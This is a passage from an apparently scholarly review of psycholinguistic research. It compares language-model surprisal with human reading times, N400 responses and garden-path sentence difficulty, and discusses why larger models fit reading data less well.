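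Nair and Oh leave open the possibility that GPT-2 fits reading times for reasons unrelated to human-like prediction, and call for experiments to test this. An experimenter could choose pairs of words that nobody guesses in a given context but whose GPT-2 probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, and match them for length, frequency and how sensible they seem. If reading times still differed, that would be better evidence that readers have finely graded expectations. If they didn't, the fine distinctions in GPT-2's probabilities probably help predict reading times only because they correlate with one of the matched properties.

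### A straight line or a logarithm

The precision of small probabilities also matters to an older dispute about how reading effort depends on predictability. Surprisal theory predicts a logarithmic relation. Brothers and Kuperberg defend a version of the facilitation view that they call proportional pre-activation, in which the time a reader saves increases linearly with probability. E-Z Reader, a well-known model of eye movements, also includes a linear effect of predictability.

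Brothers and Kuperberg varied how predictable a word was while keeping the words just before it the same. In one item, "glasses" follows "she has to wear" in all three versions, and only the opening changes. A 5-gram score would be the same each time, so differences in reading time cannot come from the last few words. Averaged over all 216 items, 91%, 20% or 1% of people guessed the word, depending on the opening.

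| Opening of the example | Average cloze probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Her vision is terrible and ... | 0.91 | 0.1 bits |
| She looks very different when ... | 0.20 | 2.3 bits |
| Her mother was adamant that ... | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

From the first row to the second, probability falls by 0.71 and surprisal rises by 2.2 bits. From the second row to the third, probability falls by only 0.19, but surprisal rises by 4.3 bits. If readers slowed down by 20 milliseconds over the first step, a linear account would predict a further slowdown of about 5 milliseconds over the second, and a logarithmic account would predict about 40.

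The reading times of 216 people, summed over the target word and the two words after it, followed the straight line. This seriously challenged surprisal theory, because the experiment controlled its sentences much more closely than studies of ordinary text do. Smith and Levy (2013) had found a logarithmic relation over six orders of magnitude of probability, but they estimated the probabilities with a language model and did not design the texts to separate the two accounts.

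Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) then reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data. The relation between probability and reading time was still linear when they used cloze probabilities, but a logarithmic relation fitted better when they used GPT-2's probabilities for the same words and reading times. GPT-2 fitted the self-paced times about as well as cloze did, so a clearly worse predictor cannot explain either result.

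Poor precision at the low end cannot easily explain the disagreement. If many of the words in the 1% condition really had probabilities far below 0.01, a logarithmic account would predict an even larger slowdown there, and the small one that Brothers and Kuperberg observed would be harder to explain. Differences in the middle of the range are a more promising explanation. In Jacobs and Grobol's comparison, Pythia's probabilities were close to people's at 1% and near 100%, but much lower in between. If GPT-2's probabilities follow the same pattern here, they put the moderately predictable words closer to the barely predictable ones. For example, if GPT-2's probabilities for the three conditions were 0.7, 0.03 and 0.01, the steps between them would be 4.5 and 1.6 bits. Slowdowns of 20 and then 7 milliseconds would fit a logarithmic account using those probabilities, but a nearly linear one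 using the cloze probabilities.

Under this explanation, the dispute depends on whether GPT-2's middle probabilities or those from the cloze data better reflect what readers expect. If GPT-2's do, they correct a flaw in the cloze data; otherwise, the logarithmic curve is an artifact of GPT-2's miscalibration.

Evidence from other texts favours a logarithmic relationship between probability and reading time, even with cloze probabilities. In Nair and Oh's data, adding raw cloze probability to the baseline raised the log likelihood by 92, compared with 150 for cloze surprisal. Shain and colleagues compared raw probability with several powers of surprisal across six reading datasets, with over 2.2 million data points. Raw probability fit worst, and ordinary surprisal fit best overall. Reading times kept rising as probability fell well below 2%, where a linear relationship would produce almost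 no further change. Cloze probabilities supported the same conclusion in Provo, the one dataset with cloze answers for every word.

Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, reused Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences but recorded eye movements instead of key presses. Predictability had a logarithmic effect on both the length of the eyes' first stop on a word and first-pass duration. The effect was clearest with GPT-2's probabilities. The preprint, *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, adds that the conclusion held when the researchers took the logarithm of the reading times, and that how often readers skipped a word also seemed to follow a logarithmic curve.

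This makes it unlikely that the sentences themselves caused the linear result. Pressing a key for each word may obscure the relation between probability and reading time, cloze probabilities may distort it, or both. For ordinary reading, a logarithmic relation now has much better support than a linear one, provided that GPT-2's probabilities are on the right scale.

The choice of language model also affects the shape of the curve relating a word's probability to its reading time. With two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-3, Shain and colleagues found a curve steeper than a logarithm, meaning that very surprising words took longer to read than their surprisal would predict. For GPT-3, reading times were best fitted by surprisal raised to the power of 2. They distrust these results because both models fitted reading times less well than GPT-2. They also suspect that GPT-3's training data included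 some of the texts, all of which are available online. That would lower GPT-3's surprisal most for the most surprising words, so each remaining bit would appear to slow readers more. But a researcher who had used only GPT-3 might have accepted a different theory, which predicts such a curve and holds that readers are under pressure to avoid sudden peaks of information.

### The same dispute in brain responses

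Studies of the N400 give different results, both on whether model probabilities predict better than people's guesses and on the shape of the curve relating a word's probability to the response. In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, Szewczyk and Federmeier (2021) reanalysed five datasets from 138 people who read sentences with expected or unexpected endings. They used the largest version of GPT-2 and placed a full stop after each target word, which in effect marked it as the end of the sentence.

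In the first dataset, a word counted as expected if at least 5% of people had guessed it. For these words, the N400 shrank roughly linearly as probability rose, and the human guesses were the better predictor. Adding cloze probability improved a regression that already contained GPT-2's probability, but not the other way round. For the unexpected words, almost all cloze probabilities were zero, so they could not explain differences in the N400. GPT-2's surprisal predicted differences of more than 4 microvolts among these words, compared with a range of about 2.5 microvolts among the expected words.

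We would expect this split if GPT-2's main advantage is precision. People's guesses do better where there are enough of them to count, and GPT-2 does better where there are almost none. Brain responses also differed among words that hardly anyone guessed, which is some evidence that people are sensitive to fine distinctions. Plausibility ratings for the endings did not reliably explain anything beyond GPT-2's surprisal. However, the N400 may reflect how well the word's meaning fits rather than how strongly the reader expected it.

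Szewczyk and Federmeier's final equation combines the two curves:

N400 = b₁ × log P(w | c) + b₂ × P(w | c)

Between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the word, the linear and logarithmic parts together were better than either alone. From 400 to 500 milliseconds, only the logarithmic part remained. The researchers suggest that the linear part comes from predicting specific words and the logarithmic part from predicting features of meaning. If a context makes each of five independent features 50% likely, a word that needs all five has a probability of about 0.03, or 5 bits of surprisal. A word that needs ten such features has a probability of about 0.001, or 10 bits. If each feature takes the same effort to activate, effort doubles from five features to ten, just as surprisal does. The logarithmic part can therefore arise even if readers don't update a probability distribution over whole sentences,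 which Levy's theory says they do. The linear part also conflicts with Levy's claim that expectations affect effort only through surprisal.

Stronger models can also predict the N400 better than people's guesses do. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) used part of the data from a study of 334 people in nine laboratories, leaving out every word that nobody had guessed. Cloze surprisal still predicted the N400 better than GPT-2 surprisal did. Adding cloze surprisal improved a regression that contained GPT-2 surprisal, but adding GPT-2 surprisal did not improve one that contained cloze surprisal. The result was reversed for GPT-3 and for RoBERTa and ALBERT, two models trained to fill gaps in text.

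Removing the unguessed words took away the models' most obvious advantage, but some of the difference in precision remained. Each cloze probability came from 30 people, so the estimate for a word with a true probability of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.09. It would be useful to repeat Nair and Oh's sampling test here, with 30 draws from GPT-3 for each sentence. If GPT-3 still came out ahead, precision could not explain its lead.

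### Which probabilities are the reader's?

Michaelov and Bergen (2024), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, tested a wider range of curves, using 37 language models and six N400 datasets. The best single predictor overall was surprisal raised to the power 0.6. This curve is flatter than a logarithm, because each further bit of surprisal adds less than the one before. Going from 0 to 10 bits raises the predictor by 4.0, but going from 10 to 20 bits raises it by only 2.1. Such a curve fitted four of the datasets best, and ordinary surprisal fitted the other two best.

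No existing theory had predicted this. The flatter curve explained nearly everything that Szewczyk and Federmeier's two-part equation did, so the N400 data were compatible with either one process with an unexplained exponent or two processes with familiar curves. But Michaelov and Bergen noticed that among words that more than 5% of people had guessed, surprisal to the power 0.6 was also the transformation most closely correlated with cloze probability, in all 30 combinations of model and dataset they checked.

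They therefore suggest that the bend may lie between the statistics of text and people's expectations, and not between expectations and effort. A regression on model probabilities cannot separate these two steps:

model probability → reader's expectation → effort

If readers' expectations equal the model's probabilities, a logarithmic curve in the reading times means that effort is logarithmic in expectation, as surprisal theory holds. But if expectation is itself a curved function of the model's probability, effort could be linear in expectation and still produce the same data. Cloze probabilities don't solve this problem, since they may also be a distorted measure of what readers expect.

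Proportional pre-activation could be reconciled with the eye-tracking results in this way, but Brothers and Kuperberg derived their straight line by assuming that readers' probabilities reflect the average statistics of the language around them. They would have to give up that assumption and explain why readers' expectations depart from those statistics in just the way needed to keep the line straight. Surprisal theory likewise has to explain why, in the original experiment, GPT-2's probabilities for the moderately predictable words are closer to readers' expectations than the guesses of about 90 people.

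The choice of predictor affects other conclusions too. Nair and Oh point to work on whether readers slow down at rare words because the words are unexpected or because rarity itself makes them hard to recognise. The share of the slowdown that surprisal can explain depends on which language model is used to calculate it. A researcher who uses the best-fitting model to decide between these explanations assumes that its probabilities match the reader's own, but the sampling experiment shows that a model can fit best for another reason.

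## Where models predict better than people can

Up to a point, language models that predict the next word better also fit reading times better. Beyond that point, the fit gets worse. One explanation is that the strongest models predict words that no ordinary reader could have expected. If so, a model could differ from readers without relying on shallow cues.

### People against models

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people guessed each token in passages of web text before the site revealed it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text collection, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice barely helped, as the seven people who each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

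The game put people at a disadvantage because tokens are often pieces of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether it shrank because people had struggled with word pieces or because the filter had removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

A second game estimated people's probabilities. Nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 people saw two candidates at a time, the actual next token and one drawn from GPT-2, and judged how likely each was. These ratios determine the probability of the correct token *y*:

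P(y | c) = 1 / Σ (P(x | c) / P(y | c))

The sum runs over every token *x*, including the correct token *y*. Suppose there are only three tokens, and a person judges one incorrect token to be twice as likely as the correct one and the other to be half as likely. The sum is 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, so the correct token has a probability of 1/3.5, or about 0.29. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of incorrect tokens and found that people did worse than the smallest GPT-2. But participants had to choose from 11 fixed percentages, and some found the scoring hard to understand, so their expectations may have been more accurate than the percentages they gave.

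*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may predict the next word better than people because they store more general knowledge. A model can therefore make better predictions than a person without being better at understanding or planning a text.

### The reversal

Until about 2022, most studies found that models that predicted the next word better also fitted reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus and eye-tracking data from the Dundee Corpus, in which ten people read newspaper editorials. Within each family, the fit to both datasets got worse with every step up in size. The agreement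 between the datasets is reassuring because the original release of Natural Stories paired reading times with the wrong words.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested versions of eight Pythia models saved during training to find where the reversal begins. Most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, which is less than 1% of their training. At that stage, model size had no systematic effect on the fit, but by the end of training, the fit worsened as model size increased.

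They also trained eight smaller models, whose fit improved with size up to a two-layer model and then declined. The results for all sizes fell on a single curve relating perplexity to fit, so size seems to affect fit mainly by changing how well a model predicts. When Oh and Linzen redid the analysis, fit in both Natural Stories and Dundee rose and then fell as predictions improved.

A model might predict the test texts too well because they were in its training data. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found little overlap between five reading datasets and two large collections of training text. The reversal also appeared in models trained on text that barely overlapped with the reading material.

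But it doesn't appear in every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much surprisal improved the log likelihood of total reading times, averaged over the later part of training. The datasets differ in size, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

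| Parameters | Detective novel | News reports | Encyclopedia-style texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2,219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2,506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2,610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,642 | 396 | 28 |

Larger models were better throughout for the novel, but the largest model was by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style texts. We would expect this if factual knowledge causes the reversal, since encyclopedias contain more facts that readers do not know. But with only one novel, Zhu and colleagues could not separate the effect of genre from other peculiarities of that dataset.

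The results also limit Michaelov and Levy's rival explanation, that fit declines as models move away from the statistics of short word sequences. The largest Chinese model moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount in the novel and the news reports. But in the novel, its fit to total reading times fell only 3% from its peak, compared with 24% in the news reports.

### Facts and phrases that readers do not know

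Oh and Linzen attribute part of the reversal to models' long-term memory, meaning what they retain from training. Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ...". A reader who knows the answer will expect "Tupelo", but many readers have never learned it or have forgotten it. In another example, the next word is "Carrington", the name of an astronomer. Llama 3 gives high probabilities to astronomers' names, including Carrington, and Oh and Linzen contrast these predictions with the answers of 41 people.

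A typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3's training data contains up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise a passage after just a few exposures. Oh and Linzen expect models to have the same advantage over people in predicting idioms such as "spill the beans" and famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence.

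Oh and Schuler's 2022 analysis supports this explanation. The words on which larger models predicted reading times worst, relative to smaller models, were mainly names, other nouns and adjectives. On the nouns and adjectives, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest, so the regression predicted reading times that were too short. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that the reversal was strongest for the rarest words. Models learned to predict those words late in training, and larger models predicted them more accurately.

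Predicting some words too well can also distort the predicted delays for others, because the regression applies the same number of milliseconds per bit to every word. Suppose that a noun delays readers by 40 milliseconds and a function word, such as "must", by 16. If a small model gives them 10 and 4 bits, a rate of 4 milliseconds per bit fits both perfectly. If a large model lowers the noun to 7 bits and leaves the function word at 4, the best single rate becomes 5.3 milliseconds per bit. That rate underestimates the noun's delay at 37 milliseconds and overestimates the function word's at 21. Oh and Schuler found such overestimates for modal verbs and conjunctions.

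Slow reading of names isn't clear evidence that people predict them less well than models do. Names take longer to read than common nouns partly because they bring more associations to mind. A reader may fully expect "Presley" after "Elvis" and still slow down on it, and the model's low surprisal would then be an accurate measure of the reader's expectation.

A study by Škrjanec and Demberg, which Oh and Linzen cite, gives more direct evidence. Some training on biology and physics textbooks improved models' fit to the reading times of people with expertise in those subjects, but too much training made the fit worse. Both effects make sense if a model fits best when its knowledge is close to the reader's.

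### Exact memory for earlier words

The other cause Oh and Linzen propose is short-term memory for the text so far. GPT-2, Pythia and most other current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each new token, attention computes a weighted combination of the earlier tokens' representations. This mechanism doesn't make words fade with time, so a transformer can retrieve a word from thousands of words back as exactly as one it has just processed.

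*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared next-word predictions by people and GPT-2 on the same five passages from spoken stories, each presented two to four times in a row. One hundred people saw the words one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they had ten seconds to type the next word, with the previous ten words on screen.

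People got slightly better at predicting the next word each time a passage was repeated, while GPT-2 became almost perfect after seeing it once. In one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words was 0.87 the first time, 0.24 the second and 0.05 the third. The drop in correlation somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when the model gets nearly every word right, its accuracy has almost no variation to correlate with human accuracy. The difference in accuracy is better evidence that GPT-2 remembers the text in a way people do not.

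Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's success to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find the previous occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. For example, one passage mentions a job "washing dogs". When "washing" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "dogs" and raises that word's probability, which requires no understanding of what the job is.

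The researchers then added a bias towards recent words in one layer, fitting its strength to people's answers for one passage and testing it on the other four. In the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers, where the copying pattern first appeared, the bias raised the correlation with people's answers by about 0.2 on repeated text and lowered it by 0.03 on text shown for the first time. It also increased perplexity on ordinary stories by more than 40%. Adding the bias to any other layer helped too, so induction heads may not be the only cause.

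Exact memory may also explain why models' surprisal underestimates how hard some sentences are for people. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt, and they slow down at the main verb more than surprisal predicts. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because they take the nearest noun, "table", as the subject. Transformers make far fewer such errors, so on these sentences they behave more like a parser than people do. For garden-path sentences, Oh and Linzen suggest similarly that a model may keep several possible structures available at once.

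### Making models forget

If the models' memory causes the mismatch, weakening that memory should improve the fit. Oh and Linzen describe several cases where this worked, including models that receive only the last few words and models that tend to lose frequent words from deeply nested sentences. But cutting off earlier words also makes a model depend more on short sequences, so the improvement is consistent with both Michaelov and Levy's explanation and one based on memory.

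Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, built forgetting into the attention mechanism. They used ALiBi, a technique that Press and colleagues had developed to help transformers handle longer texts. It subtracts a penalty from each earlier token's attention score in proportion to its distance:

new score = old score − m × distance

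Softmax then turns this into exponential decay. With *m* = 1/4, a token ten places back has its weight multiplied by e^(−2.5), or 0.08, relative to the current token. With *m* = 1/256, the factor is 0.96. The model had several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own rate, so the weights decayed quickly in some heads and hardly at all in others.

Clark and colleagues tested small models on six reading datasets. Adding the penalty to a model that was already trained made the overall fit worse, but including it during training improved the log likelihood by more than 400 over a standard model, across about 730,000 reading times. The mixture of rates seemed to matter, perhaps because different heads could follow different grammatical relations.

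Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, obtained the opposite result with another form of forgetting. Their models remembered the last ten tokens perfectly, but their memory of earlier tokens declined along a single fixed curve. The models were trained on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts a child might encounter. For each forgetful model, the researchers trained a standard one with the same starting values and order of examples.

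| | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar test, percentage points | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Fit to Natural Stories, log likelihood | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to Dundee, log likelihood | −17 | −18 |

Forgetting improved the models' grammar and next-word prediction but worsened their fit to reading times. The usual explanations do not account for this. The models were trained on far too little text to have superhuman knowledge. The fit did worsen most on rare words, but the regressions did not systematically underestimate reading times for those words. A model can therefore have a more human-like memory and still be worse at predicting reading times. The two experiments used different decay curves, neither of which is a detailed model of human forgetting.

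The evidence for limiting the training text is clearer, since models fit best after about two billion tokens. But that is still far more text than a 12-year-old has encountered, and fit does not always improve as training approaches a human amount. In Thamma and Heilbron's experiment, models trained on 100 million words fitted better than those trained on 10 million. Oh and Linzen add that people also learn from their senses, which makes it hard to decide what text a human-like model should receive.

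Researchers can also train a model directly on reading times, as *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) did, improving the fit on most of the held-out data. As with training on cloze answers, the improvement shows that a model's probabilities can move closer to people's, but not that the model now forgets or reasons as people do.

### Instruction tuning and prompts

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't reliably make its probabilities more like a reader's. Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried to correct tuned models with prompts. In some prompts, they asked for simple or complex grammar. In others, they told the model that people predict less well than language models and make careless errors, and asked it to predict like a person.

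The prompts changed the models' writing as intended, but did little to improve the fit of their surprisal. On the Dundee data, every prompt lowered the average fit in all three families of tuned models. Some prompts improved the fit when the researchers used entropy instead, and requests for simple language generally worked better than requests for complex language. Even so, 448 of 468 results were worse than expected from base models of equal perplexity, and no prompted model fitted as well as the best small base models.

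Kuribayashi and colleagues also asked the models to rank the words of a sentence by how hard people would find them. The rankings' correlations with reading times ranged from −0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal from the same models. The researchers suggest that tuning may distort the statistics learned from ordinary text, or that it rewards correct answers to a far wider range of questions than any one person could answer.

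### Superhuman or shallow?

A poor fit to reading times does not by itself show that a model uses shallow cues. A model that predicts "Tupelo" or correctly finds the subject of a nested sentence may fail to match readers because it is more accurate than they are. But greater accuracy cannot explain every mismatch. Pythia-160M usually failed to rank people's most common cloze answer first, though most of the sentences need no special knowledge. Larger models match cloze answers and the N400 better even as their fit to reading times declines, so it is too strong to say that better models generally become less human-like.

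Both explanations can be true at once. Most people cannot copy a repeated passage word for word, but doing so is a shallow way to predict. The same is true of predicting "Tupelo" if the model has merely memorized a sentence that contains it.

The kind of error a model makes helps distinguish the explanations. Extra knowledge or better memory should lower the surprisal of correct words that readers do not expect. A shallow cue should also raise the probability of wrong words, such as "are" after "The key to the doors". Average fit to reading times combines both kinds of error, so researchers need to examine individual sentences.

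Oh and Linzen propose testing the role of long-term memory by timing people as they read facts about real people and places, then asking which facts they already knew. If differences in knowledge cause the mismatch between surprisal and reading times, a model's surprisal should predict reading times better for people who knew a fact than for people who didn't. Rewording the facts would also check how the model stores them. A model that predicts "Tupelo" only in a familiar sentence has probably memorised the wording, while one that predicts it across many unfamiliar sentences has learned something more general.

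For short-term memory, they suggest texts that require readers to recall a list or a character's name, with different list lengths and distances. If memory is responsible, the gap between people and models should grow as recall becomes harder. A further test could separate exact memory of the wording from an understanding of events. For example, a story could say twice that Anna keeps her keys in the drawer, and then that she has moved them to her coat. When she later "took her keys out of the ...", copying the earlier phrase favours "drawer", but keeping track of the story favours "coat". A model that predicts "coat" even after a long stretch of text is not just copying, though it may have a better memory than most readers.

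## Sentences that mislead readers

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) points out that theories of reading disagree most about rare constructions, while ordinary text consists mostly of simple ones. A model that failed on every rare construction would lose almost nothing in overall fit. Predictors that ignore context also do well on ordinary text. In the paper's experiment, a regression with only word length, frequency and position explained the differences between words in ordinary sentences about as well as one that also included surprisal.

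Experimenters can avoid both problems by writing rare constructions in pairs of sentences. Like Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences, those in each pair share a critical word but differ in the words before it. The best-studied pairs use garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest one structure before later words reveal another.

### Three kinds of garden path

Researchers have concentrated on three types, labelled here by their first verb.

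| Type | Sentence | What readers first assume | What the sentence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| fed | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | She gave food to the lamb | Someone served her lamb, and she remained calm |
| found | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | She found a lamb | She learned that the lamb was still calm |
| attacked | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | She attacked the lamb | She attacked, and the lamb stayed calm |

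The words or comma in brackets make the structure clear before "remained" appears. Without them, most readers settle on the wrong structure, and "remained" doesn't fit it. The garden-path effect is how much longer readers spend on "remained" and the next few words than they do in the clear version.

Surprisal theory explains this delay without any special mechanism. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", a reader thinks there is a 15/16 chance that the girl is feeding the lamb and a 1/16 chance that someone served her lamb. "Remained" is grammatical only if someone served her. If its probability in that case is 1/64, its overall probability is 1/16 × 1/64, or 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of surprisal. In the clear version, the reader already knows that someone served her, so "remained" has a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprisal. Under the theory, the 4 extra bits in the misleading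 version should account for the whole delay.

According to some older theories, readers keep only one or a few structures in mind. When the next word fits none of them, readers have to go back and build another, which is called reanalysis. On this view, the delay includes the time spent rebuilding, however probable the word was.

Language models assign "remained" a higher surprisal in the misleading versions. A predictor that counted only three-word sequences could not do this, because "the lamb" comes just before "remained" in both versions. The models must therefore use earlier parts of the sentence, as readers do. Predicting the size of the delay from surprisal is a harder test.

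### From bits to milliseconds

The method for testing this comes from van Schijndel and Linzen's *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (2021). Under surprisal theory, each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time wherever it occurs. They therefore measured how much time a bit adds in ordinary sentences and used that to predict the delay on garden-path sentences. With surprisal from an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, each extra bit slowed readers by 1.1 milliseconds on the next word and by about 0.4 milliseconds on each of the two words after that, roughly 2 milliseconds in total.

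The predicted delays were much too small. The model also predicted a longer delay for "found" sentences than for "attacked" sentences, but readers slowed down more on the "attacked" sentences. Wikipedia's long sentences might have made complex structures seem too common, so van Schijndel and Linzen trained a second LSTM on soap opera dialogue, where the average sentence has 9 words instead of 27, but the predicted delays were just as small.

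Their reading times came from groups of 224 and 73 people, too few to compare the three types reliably. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people and published the data as the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark. They wrote 24 sets of sentences in which all three types shared the same critical words, such as "remained relatively calm". Each participant read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 experimental ones, with no more than four from any one condition, to keep readers from getting used to the misleading structures. A question followed every sentence, and some questions tested whether the reader had arrived at the right structure, such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?"

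| Type | Delay on the word after "remained" | Correct answers, misleading version | Correct answers, clear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| fed | 202 ms | 44% | 78% |
| attacked | 150 ms | 37% | 63% |
| found | 64 ms | 79% | 87% |

For the "fed" sentences, GPT-2's surprisal predicted a delay of 7 milliseconds. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified version of the calculation for "remained" and the two words after it together. GPT-2's surprisal for those words is about 4 bits higher in the misleading version, and a bit costs about 2 milliseconds:

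4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer, nearly 40 times the prediction.

Papers quote different ratios for the same data because they make different comparisons. The figure of nearly 40 covers three words. For the single word after "remained", Huang and colleagues give a ratio of 31, using the LSTM's prediction of 6.6 milliseconds, and GPT-2's prediction gives 28. The ratio also depends on the type of sentence, and is about 10 for "found". Taking the logarithm of the reading times reduces the influence of very long pauses and roughly halves the estimated delays. Across all the constructions in the benchmark, the ratios run from 5 to 31 with raw times and from 3 to 27 with logarithms. Huang and colleagues prefer raw times because surprisal theory predicts a fixed number of milliseconds per bit, not a fixed percentage.

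Assuming a longer delay per bit would not fix the predictions. At 20 milliseconds per bit, surprisal would predict roughly the right delay for "found", but only a third of the delay for "fed". It would also predict a 200-millisecond delay for every 10-bit word in ordinary text, where readers slow down far less.

The benchmark also includes grammatical errors, such as "the doctors stops working". These slowed readers by 57 milliseconds, while the models predicted a delay of around 8. The models predicted about the same delay, 7 milliseconds, for a "fed" sentence, which slowed readers three and a half times as much as an error did. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss an error as a misprint or a lapse of memory. A "fed" sentence, however, has a correct structure, which readers may spend time finding.

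Many readers apparently never found the correct structure. More than half answered that the girl had fed the lamb, although that reading leaves no role for "remained". If readers simply shifted their belief to the structures that still fit, as surprisal theory assumes, they should have ended up almost certain that someone had served her the lamb. The answers for "attacked" are harder to interpret, because readers could reasonably guess that the girl attacked the lamb even when a comma separates "attacked" from "the lamb".

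### Different expectations or extra work

Huang and colleagues see two possible explanations for the shortfall, and both could be true. People's expectations may differ from the models' probabilities, so that readers find "remained" far more surprising than GPT-2's probability for it implies. Or readers may slow down partly to do work that doesn't depend on how probable the word was, such as reanalyzing the sentence.

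Reanalysis can explain why some types of misleading sentences are harder than others. In "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the lamb is still part of what the girl found out, so readers can keep much of the structure they have built. In the "attacked" sentence, they have to take the lamb out of one clause and make it the subject of another. Researchers disagree about whether readers repair the old structure or process the words again from the start. Few reanalysis accounts predict how long the delay will be in milliseconds.

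To measure expectations directly, Huang and colleagues also asked 332 people to continue fragments such as "The little girl found the lamb ..." and counted how often the continuation fitted the structure of the full sentence. For "found" sentences, the delay was shorter when more of the continuations fitted, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlations for "fed" and "attacked" sentences were −0.10 and −0.26, neither statistically significant. This suggests that expectations explain much of the delay in "found" sentences, the mildest garden path, but not in the severe ones. However, with only 24 sentences of each type, the experiment could have missed a moderate relation.

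People might also give more weight to structure than to the choice of word. In the earlier example, the 10 bits for "remained" consist of 4 bits for learning that someone served the girl and 6 bits for the word itself:

−log₂(1/1,024) = −log₂(1/16) − log₂(1/64)

Surprisal theory predicts the same delay for each bit of surprisal, whether it comes from the sentence's structure or from the particular word. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) estimated these two parts separately and allowed them to slow readers by different amounts. The predicted delays grew but remained far below the human ones. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that garden-path difficulty is best explained by changes in readers' beliefs about structure alone, and identifies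 these changes with reanalysis. Levy's proof that a change in belief equals surprisal does not apply to this measure, because the proof concerns beliefs about structure and words together.

### A parser with limited options

Oh and Linzen suggested that a language model may keep several structures available at once where a reader keeps few. If so, a model with fewer structures should predict longer delays. Nobody can set this number directly in GPT-2, so Timkey, Dillon and Linzen used a recurrent neural network grammar, a model that builds explicit sentence structures and predicts each word from them. At every word, it keeps only the *k* most probable structures and averages their predictions:

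P(w | c) = Σ P(w | s, c) × P(s | c)

The sum includes only the structures *s* that it has kept. If it has dropped the structure in which someone served the girl, "remained" is ungrammatical under all the others and should have a very low probability.

Timkey and colleagues trained 20 of these parsers and tested each with twelve values of *k* between 1 and 1,000. The predicted delays were longest when the parser kept between 2 and 10 structures. They were shortest when it kept only one, because that structure was often a poor one, which made "remained" about equally unlikely in both versions. The predicted delays were far shorter than the human delays at every setting, and they were still far too short when the researchers removed every correct structure by hand so that the parser was certain to be misled. Parsers that kept more structures fitted ordinary sentences better, so no single limit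 suited both kinds of sentence.

This is strong evidence that the number of structures doesn't explain the shortfall, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that human readers have different expectations. That's because the parser still gave "remained" too much probability when only wrong structures were left, and a human reader might be much stricter about what is grammatical.

However, a reader could plausibly be only so strict. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds requires 150 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 10^45. A reader who allowed even a one-in-a-million chance of having misread the sentence would give "remained" a much higher probability than that. Different expectations could therefore explain the full delay only if each bit added far more time than it seems to in ordinary sentences.

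### When the eyes go back

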